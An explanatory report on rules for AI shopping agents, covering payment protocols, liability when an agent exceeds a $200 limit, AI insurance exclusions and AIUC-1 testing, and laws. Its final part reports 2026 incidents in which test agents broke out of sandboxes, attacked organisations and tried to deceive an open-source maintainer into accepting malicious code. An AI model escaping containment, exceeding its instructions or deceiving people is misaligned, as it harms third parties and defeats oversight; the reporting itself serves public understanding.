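AI companies have written payment protocols too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with much the same issues as Verifiable Intent, which Google helped Mastercard develop. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that AP2 uses two signed records. The Intent Mandate contains the user's instructions, and the Cart Mandate confirms a particular purchase, either because the user approved it or because the agent stayed within those instructions.

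If the user is watching, the agent can show the two seats at $198 and wait for approval. A user who is asleep when tickets go on sale has to approve the purchase in advance. Google added this option, called "Human Not Present", in version 0.2. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* uses limited-run tickets as the example. The Intent Mandate matters more when the user is absent, because nobody sees the basket before the agent pays.

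OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed with the payments company Stripe, lets an assistant such as ChatGPT pass an order to a shop's own systems, so that the shop can accept it, take the payment and deliver the goods. EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* reports that OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT. Stripe provides a payment token that works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

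| Protocol | Main purpose | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Proving what the user authorised | FIDO Alliance, since Google donated it in April 2026 |
| Verifiable Intent | Proving what the user authorised | FIDO Alliance, as Mastercard's contribution |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Passing an order and payment from an assistant to a shop | OpenAI and Stripe, which published it as an open standard in 2025 |
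| Trusted Agent Protocol | Letting a shop recognise an approved agent | Visa, which published it as an open framework |

When the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association best known for the standards behind passkeys, announced its work on agents, members from Mastercard and Visa chaired the group developing payment standards. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired a separate group on how agents prove whom they act for. Google therefore gave up sole control of its protocol to a body where the two card networks lead the work on payments. That is broader than control by one company, but shoppers have no obvious representative among the chairs of either group, much as pedestrians had none on the Hoover committees.

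A shop may have to support several of these systems to reach everyone's agents. 451 Research (2026), in a report that Visa distributes, calls the field "fragmented" and names two more protocols, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and one from Stripe for payments between machines. In April, Visa (2026) launched a pilot that offers shops a single connection for all of them and also accepts cards from other networks. This would save shops a good deal of work and give Visa a place in purchases that start on a rival's protocol.

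### Two attempts at common rules

Rain announced the Agentic Payments Alliance on 18 August 2026. The alliance plans to carry out research, lobby on regulation, and test standards for identifying and authorising agents. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that it aims to standardise these functions across companies. At launch, the members had yet to write a charter.

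Rain's chief executive, Farooq Malik, argued that "no single company" should decide how agents spend other people's money. He wanted regulators and the people building agents to take part alongside payment companies. The 26 founding members are a narrower group that includes Visa, Mastercard, the payment processor Fiserv, the money-transfer company Remitly and many cryptocurrency firms. None is a regulator, consumer group, retailer or leading AI laboratory. Hoover's 1926 committee also had gaps, but it included railway unions and police chiefs, who argued with the motor clubs.

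Rain also sells limited-use cards for agents and gives founding members early access to its start-up programme. The alliance has at least brought competitors together, but it has not yet published any binding rules.

The other project started on 10 September, when Visa and Mastercard agreed to develop a "Know-Your-Agent" framework with Ant International, a Singapore-based company that connects digital wallets across Asia and elsewhere. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks must make before opening an account. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the framework would let card networks, wallets and marketplaces recognise agents that another of them already trusts. The three companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a forum that Singapore's central bank convenes, so a public authority has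 some part in the project.

Suppose an American's agent, registered with Visa, wants to buy from a shop in Malaysia that takes payment through a wallet on Ant's network. A common framework would let Ant start from Visa's check instead of investigating the agent from scratch. But each company keeps its own approval process and risk controls, so Ant could still reject the agent. The model driver's licence act of 1926 went further by requiring states to honour each other's licences.

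Payments Dive reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, has promised to change the company's rules "with full buy-in from the entire ecosystem". In practice, the companies in these groups will find it easiest to object.

### A $200 limit and a $350 purchase

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a winter coat for at most $200. The agent buys one for $350 from an honest shop, which delivers it. Who bears the loss under American law depends on how the user paid and what they do next.

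| What happened | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| The card credential had a $200 cap | Nobody, because the payment fails |
| Credit card, and the user keeps the coat | The user |
| Credit card, and the user rejects the coat and wins a dispute | The shop |
| Debit card, and the user had given the agent the card details | The user |
| A thief stole the card details and bought the coat | A bank or the shop, apart from $50 at most if the user reports it promptly |

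A credit card user's best-known protection is the $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use. If it applied, the user would owe $50 and somebody else would have to cover the other $300. But a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority if the user's conduct gave the shop good reason to think the agent could buy. Goodwin considers this standard arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. The shop saw a valid card and an ordinary order, and had no way of knowing about the $200.

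Credit-card users can also dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. A user who sends a coat straight back has a better case than one who wears it. The shop can reply that it delivered what the agent ordered, at the price the agent accepted. Goodwin expects some users who dislike an agent's choice to claim that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If the bank sides with the user, the shop normally loses the money, and a shop with too many chargebacks can lose its payment processor. Large retailers can require the agent's provider by contract to cover these losses, but small shops rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

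Debit-card rules are harsher. If a user gives someone the means to make payments, the law presumes that person's payments are authorised, even those the user never intended, unless the user had already told the bank to stop accepting them. According to Backbase, a customer's liability for unauthorised debit payments is limited to $50 if they report the loss within two days, with higher limits after that. Authorised payments have no such limit, so the user in this example would lose $350 but have a coat worth perhaps that much.

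Some lawyers think banks could still end up paying. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), an Iowa law firm, asks whether a customer who gives an agent a debit card has authorised it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The firm points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers. A bank would probably answer that the transfer was correct because it sent the shop the exact amount requested.

Congress also wrote these rules with human helpers in mind, and no court has settled how they apply to software. A user might argue that an agent is not a "person" to whom anyone can give a card, but a bank could reply that the user then made the purchase personally, using the agent as a tool. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that, in the Perplexity case, the court treated the person directing the agent as the one responsible for visiting a site. But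 the court was applying a hacking law, and a court could see payments differently.

Better records could change the result for credit cards. If the shop had received a signed mandate with a $200 limit and charged $350 anyway, it could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority. A shop might then prefer not to see the mandate, unless the networks made checking it a condition of winning a dispute.

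### Who should cover the agent's mistakes

The user can also try to recover the extra $150 from the agent's provider. Goodwin considers the provider's liability the main unsettled question. Payment laws don't settle it, so courts would look at what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A written limit of $200 makes this case easy. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user didn't specify a minimum layover, and most people wouldn't think they had to.

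Even in the easy case, $150 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Visa can fine companies that break its rules, but a fine does not repay the user. Mastercard has promised the same protections for agents' purchases as for other card purchases, including the right to dispute some credit-card purchases. But the shop bears the loss if a dispute succeeds, and the protection against unauthorised use may not apply. The promise leaves open whether the agent's provider ever has to pay. When Sataua asked who would be responsible if an agent bought the wrong thing, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

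Banks and payment companies discussed who should bear the losses when AI agents exceed shoppers' instructions at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists considered how banks could check what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see only what the agent spent. They also discussed the danger of giving an agent more access to a bank account than a purchase requires. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

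This view has much in common with the $50 cap of 1970, which put the cost of fraud on the businesses best able to reduce it. Here that business is the agent's provider, because banks and merchants cannot retrain another company's agent. If an agent overspent by $150 once in every 1,000 purchases, a provider that had to refund the excess would pay an average of 15 cents per purchase, and it could save half of that by halving the errors. Without that duty, the provider would save no money by fixing the errors, though it might keep some customers' goodwill.

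The argument is weaker when the instructions are vague. If users could make the provider pay for every purchase they regretted, some would give careless instructions or claim afterwards that they had wanted something else. The provider would have to raise its prices or keep asking for confirmation, which would make the agent less useful to everyone. Requiring providers to refund anything above a recorded limit would avoid most of these problems. But it would give them a reason to record limits clearly only if they also had to bear the loss when there was no record.

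The attorney's view is not yet law. New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, was more general in June, when she told a Federal Reserve conference that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). A July bill in Congress would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require records that connect the agent, the shop and the payment service (Fortune, 2026). For now, the networks decide how much of that connection a company has to prove.

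### Few shoppers want to hand over the card

Payment companies expect agents to handle large sums. Rain cites a McKinsey projection of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in global sales by 2030. Visa's list of European banks shows that agents can complete real purchases, but not how often customers use agents to make them.

Surveys suggest that most people are not ready to let AI agents buy things without their approval. ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, commissioned a survey of people in the United States and Britain who buy fashion items. Only 7 per cent would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions they had set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. They were more interested in help finding bargains, with price-drop alerts and comparisons between shops each appealing to 35 per cent.

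The survey covered only fashion, where many people enjoy choosing, so they may feel differently about routine purchases such as printer ink. But Mastercard also found that more than two-thirds of consumers do not yet trust AI agents, mainly because of worries about security, privacy and control. Mastercard has an interest in showing demand for its security products, but an equally strong one in showing that people want to shop with agents. In the same publication, it reports that 78 per cent of financial institutions expect agents to cause a significant rise in fraud.

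People who have never used an agent may also change their minds after a few successful purchases. If the networks believe that a lack of trust is holding agents back, they have a commercial reason to write rules that protect buyers. A clear promise to refund overspending would probably reassure more people than a better record of how it happened.

### Where the networks' power ends

A card network has no leverage over an agent that makes no payments. An agent can reload a ticket page fifty times a second, post fake restaurant reviews or send thousands of unwanted emails without making a payment that Visa could decline. If the company running that agent also runs a shopping agent, Visa could in theory threaten to remove the company from its network for the first agent's conduct. But Visa would then be judging behaviour it cannot observe, and a company whose agents never need card payments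 could ignore the threat.

Agents can also pay by bank transfer. In the United States, state commercial law governs business bank transfers and all wire transfers. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment, even if it was unauthorised. A firm whose agent wires $35,000 to a supplier instead of $20,000 cannot use a chargeback to recover the difference.

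Stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, give agents another way to pay without cards. Sellers may like them because the payments are hard to reverse and can be cheaper than card payments. Buyers would lose the chargeback unless the new system's operator offered something similar. The card networks are trying to keep this business too. Rain's customers hold stablecoins but spend them with cards, so Visa's or Mastercard's rules still apply to their purchases.

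The networks collect fees on card payments, so they have a financial interest in agents paying by card. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide described their work on agents as "a land grab for infrastructure standards" that could keep sales on their systems for decades. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) finds the same contest in payments between businesses, where the networks want to control who gives software permission to pay.

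A payment network loses customers if agents empty their accounts, so it wants limits that work. Spending caps and tokens that a user can cancel are useful whoever profits from them. The network has less reason to care about costs that fall on shops, which often have to take cards whatever the rules are. It has even less reason to approve an agent that appeals to shoppers mainly by finding them a cheaper way to pay. It could reject such an agent as a security risk, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

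## Insurers as rule-makers for agents, 2025 and 2026

A card network can cap an agent's spending, but the cap doesn't compensate a stranger the agent harms. The company running the agent will probably ask its liability insurer to pay. Until recently most business policies did not mention AI. In 2026 American insurers began adding clauses that exclude it, while a few specialists sold cover for agents that had passed safety tests.

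### How an insurer can influence its customers

Suppose a hotel wants insurance for an agent that orders its supplies. The insurer can cover the agent only if the hotel takes certain precautions, such as setting a spending limit the model can't override and keeping a log of every order. If the hotel turns off the log, it may lose the right to claim. The insurer can also charge less for an agent that does well in tests, inspect the agent during the year, or refuse to cover it. Because the insurer handles claims from many customers, it can learn which precautions prevent losses and require them in later policies.

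Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to control agents more directly. Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk.

These methods work only on customers who want to keep their insurance, and only for harm the insurer might have to pay for. Fans who wait longer because an agent keeps reloading a ticket page are unlikely to sue, so the insurer has little financial reason to forbid the reloading.

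### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses that injure people, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as libel. The Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, describes the exclusions in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

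| Form | Cover it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

Each form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. If the hotel's agent orders the wrong pool chemical and it burns a guest, an insurer using the first form could refuse to pay, but an insurer using the second would still have to cover the injury.

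A builder might use AI for only one estimate and do everything else conventionally. Rosanes warns in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the first form could still exclude a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

The agent that bought concert tickets for the wrong day caused a financial loss but no injury or damage, so general liability insurance would not normally have covered it anyway. Companies insure against such mistakes with errors and omissions policies. For these and some other policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS objects to the word "alleged" because a company could lose its cover if an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to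 do with the harm.

Rosanes reports a count of 4,078 state-level records of insurers filing these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. An insurer that files in many states is counted many times, and CSIS puts the number of insurance groups at just over 60. Filing a form gives an insurer the option of using it, not an obligation, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

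State regulators rarely refused insurers' requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding that they approved more than 80 per cent of those from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators had approved about 41 per cent of filings by late April and refused less than 1 per cent. Many of the rest were probably still awaiting a decision.

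Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Agents pose a problem for insurers because policies are usually written for break-ins. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might then expose customers' data without any hacker involved. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on separate exclusions for agents.

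Insurance exclusions for AI don't specify how a company should run an agent safely, so CSIS seems to go too far in calling insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI. An exclusion might persuade a company not to use an agent, but only if the company knows about it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, believes many businesses have lost AI cover without realising it, and says most have not bought a dedicated AI policy either (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

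### Policies written for AI

| Seller | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | AI that performs worse than promised | Pays if accuracy falls below an agreed target |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo, at Lloyd's, since January 2026 | Claims over a company's use of generative AI | Excludes firms that build or modify AI systems to sell |
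| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, after certification |

These limits would cover most mistakes by a hotel's purchasing agent but not the largest claims against an AI laboratory. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, in a single copyright settlement.

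Firms that deploy agents need insurance partly because the AI laboratories limit their own liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual-property claims. If a firm pays OpenAI $2,000 a month and its agent causes a $1 million loss, the firm could recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI under that cap.

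The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. According to CSIS, more than 90 per cent wanted AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. Their answers didn't commit them to buying it, however, and a 10 per cent increase may not be enough to cover the risk.

### AIUC-1: testing before cover

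AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). It ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for agent safety and reliability. According to LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, auditors examine a company's policies and technical safeguards, and its agents face thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. An attack might use a web page with hidden instructions.

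The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy backed by the standard in February 2026, after more than 5,000 simulations. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Since June, certified companies have been able to show their status on a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group.

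This resembles a driving test that the driver must retake every three months, except that a company can legally run an agent that hasn't taken it. Repeated testing suits agents because a new model or tool can suddenly change their behavior.

AIUC has a conflict of interest, though. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that claims against badly tested agents would cost AIUC money. How much this restrains the company depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. It is also too early to tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses, because the first policy is less than a year old.

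### Little history and fast-changing models

Car insurers in Massachusetts could set their 1927 premiums using claims from 1924. Insurers have much less data on agents. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. Known losses from generative AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

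AI incidents may be falling relative to use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report an AIUC analysis in which incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350 per cent a year. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent. They warn that the data are noisy. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, and lawsuits now include claims for wrongful death.

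Data from past claims also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, while companies give their agents more consequential work. They propose basing premiums partly on recent test results and on how much a customer uses its agents, much as some car insurers use devices that record driving.

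Lead author Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers relied more on testing. The argument still makes sense, but a test predicts insurance claims only if it resembles the agent's real work. A voice agent that resists 5,000 attacks might still misquote a price to an ordinary caller.

### One model behind many customers

More data would not solve the problem of many customers suffering losses at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, expects annual losses of $1,000 per policy, or $10 million in total.

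The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about $9,950 for a single policy. For the average across *n* policies, it is:

$$9{,}950 \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses. If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the result is about $100, so an insurer that charged $1,300 per policy would almost never run short, ignoring expenses. With a correlation of only 0.05, the result is about $2,200, more than twice the expected loss, and selling more policies barely reduces it. With a million customers, it would still be about $2,200, compared with $10 if losses were independent.

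A shared model could produce that correlation if it had a serious defect in one year out of a hundred:

| | Ordinary year | Year with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 99% | 1% |
| Customers with a loss | about 78 | about 2,300 |
| Total claims | $7.8 million | $231 million |

The average is still $10 million a year. An insurer could go decades without seeing the bad year and conclude that its premiums were too high. To survive that year, it would need about $220 million in addition to its premiums. If investors wanted an extra 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, each customer would have to pay nearly $1,800 on top of the $1,000 expected loss.

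Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. They also estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that don't mention AI, and nobody has priced this exposure. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier until the industry can measure that risk.

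Such an exclusion would protect the insurer but leave customers without cover for the defect they can do least about. It would also cause disputes. If the hotel's agent orders the wrong chemical, the fault might lie in the laboratory's model or in the software the deploying firm built around it, and without detailed logs nobody could show which. An insurer that adopts the exclusion therefore has a reason to require logs, which would also help an injured guest find out whom to sue.

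### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often regulate risky conduct better than governments can, because insurers gather detailed information about risk and lose money if they misjudge it.

Trout and colleagues cite medical malpractice insurance as an example. Insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling past claims to find out what was harming patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment may explain part of the fall, but insurers did use claims data and prices to change what doctors did.

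Their example from motoring is weaker. They credit the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but most of that fall came before insurers founded the institute in 1959. Its later crash ratings are more likely to have saved lives.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, answered the general case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer, partly because of competition. If an insurer spends $5 million to discover that a safeguard halves agents' errors, its rivals can require the same safeguard without paying for the research. An insurer with strict conditions may also lose customers to a less demanding one.

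Cyber insurance gives this view considerable support. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and checked customers' security only superficially. Insurers also routinely reimbursed customers for ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. But they eventually made many customers adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think requiring this earlier might have lessened the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

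The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require standard reports of AI incidents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share their data and governments to require reports of severe incidents. CSIS wants a federal incident database, and it also wants licensed organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

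Abraham is more optimistic about whether companies will be able to buy cover. He and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a specialist market would grow. This is compatible with his doubts about regulation, since insurers could sell plenty of AI cover and still do little to make agents safer.

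### Compulsory cover and public backstops

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, which means that the victim would not have to prove carelessness. The paper's case for compulsory insurance is much like the one for drivers, since a company or user with few assets could cause more harm than it could pay for. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He hopes insurers' checks would push the companies to invest in safety.

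The Massachusetts law of 1927 got more victims paid but had no visible effect on road deaths, so Bengio's hope is less certain than the benefit to victims. An insurance requirement also works only if somebody will sell the insurance. If a state required $100 million of cover for an agent and no insurer offered more than $50 million, the state would have banned the agent. Massachusetts dealt with a similar problem by letting drivers appeal when an insurer cancelled their policies. Forcing insurers to accept agents they could not assess would be riskier, because one defect could produce thousands of claims.

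Most proposals rely on governments to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing up to $50 billion and almost none above that. They outline a system based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Each AI developer would carry about $500 million of private cover. The developers together would fund the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that.

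The shared layer would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and good results earned insurance discounts. But America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator. CSIS points out that a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in every industry, and officials would have to decide which losses the model had caused.

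Vague wording could delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers argued that their policies excluded the attack as an act of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, was not settled until January 2024. CSIS wants Congress to define an AI catastrophe in advance, but to wait for better loss data before committing public money. Waiting is also risky. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major building projects stopped until governments stepped in.

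China is moving in the opposite direction from American insurers. In March 2026 four government bodies made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves to support it. This should make cover easier to buy, but an insurer that expects the state to share its losses may check its customers less carefully.

### Before insurers' conditions could bind most agents

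Before insurers could set rules for most agents, most companies running agents would have to need insurance that explicitly covers them. A law could require it, or large customers could demand it from their suppliers, as they already do with other kinds of insurance. Policies that don't mention AI would also have to become rare, because a company that thinks its ordinary policy covers its agent has no reason to accept an AI insurer's conditions.

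Insurers would also need a way to check that customers kept to those conditions between renewals. A hotel could pass a test in January and give its agent access to its bank account in March. Trout and colleagues suggest that laboratories and cloud companies could supply data on how customers use their models. Hotels might object to an insurer watching their business so closely, and the laboratories would gain influence over which of their customers could get insurance.

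The main insurers would also have to ask for similar precautions, or companies would choose the least demanding insurer. Competition law limits how far insurers can agree on those precautions among themselves. Trout and colleagues would leave the co-ordination to industry bodies, regulators and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers).

Even then, the biggest laboratories might escape outside insurers' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they would own. A captive could set conditions for its owner, but the owner could change them.

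An insurance requirement would be hardest to enforce on people who run agents for themselves. Massachusetts could enforce its car insurance law by refusing number plates to uninsured owners, but running an agent on a home computer requires no similar registration. Visa or Mastercard could demand proof of insurance before registering an agent for payments, but this would not affect an agent that never buys anything.

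## Legislatures, regulators and courts, 2024 to 2026

Card networks and insurers can set conditions only for people and companies that want their services. A legislature can also bind someone who runs an agent at home and has no contract with a bank or insurer about it. Until the summer of 2026, the case for such laws rested largely on forecasts. Then agents being tested at two laboratories and a government institute acted against real organisations.

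### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

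The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a third case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

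AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also turned off filters that block misuse and set up some runs wrongly, so that the task seemed impossible within the rules. The figure of ten runs in 122 therefore gives little idea of how often a commercial product would do this. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

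In all three cases, the organisation running the test came forward. The maintainer of a small software project might be unable to identify an anonymous operator, since the only names available could be ones the agent had invented.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must assess and limit the harm those models could do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests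 for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but described requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc notes that the Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

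The Commission may lack the power it needs, because the AI Act exempts research and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The exemption makes sense for a model that stays inside the laboratory but is much harder to justify once the model has broken into somebody else's computers. The Commission would still need a basis in the Act for drawing that line.

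The Act's duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Hugging Face breach may not count as a serious incident under the Act's definition for AI systems. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. An agent can copy a company's confidential files without damaging anything physical. The Commission has tried to work around this gap in its guidelines for AI models.

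### Who is liable today

A fine would not compensate the organisations that the agents attacked. Those organisations would have to seek compensation under the law of contract, negligence or defective products.

American contract law dealt with automated buying and selling long before AI agents. The body of uniform-law commissioners that worked on the vehicle code in the 1920s also produced the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. The act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A federal law of 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So a user whose agent buys a $350 coat probably can't cancel the sale just because software placed the order.

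The 1999 Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering ten coats instead of one on a site that gives no chance to correct the error. Its wording does not clearly cover mistakes made by a user's own agent.

When an AI agent injures someone, the victim usually has to prove negligence. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a hotel's agent orders the wrong pool chemical and it burns a guest, the hotel cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so the hotel can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the supplier mislabelled the drum.

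The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some victims to get compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue an importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have dealt with AI liability more broadly.

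| What the agent does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a $350 coat despite a $200 limit | The user probably owes the shop, and may have a claim against the agent's provider | Contract and consumer law apply, not the new directive |
| Orders a chemical that burns a hotel guest | The hotel or the agent's builders, if they were careless | The hotel under national law, or the software's manufacturer if the software was defective |
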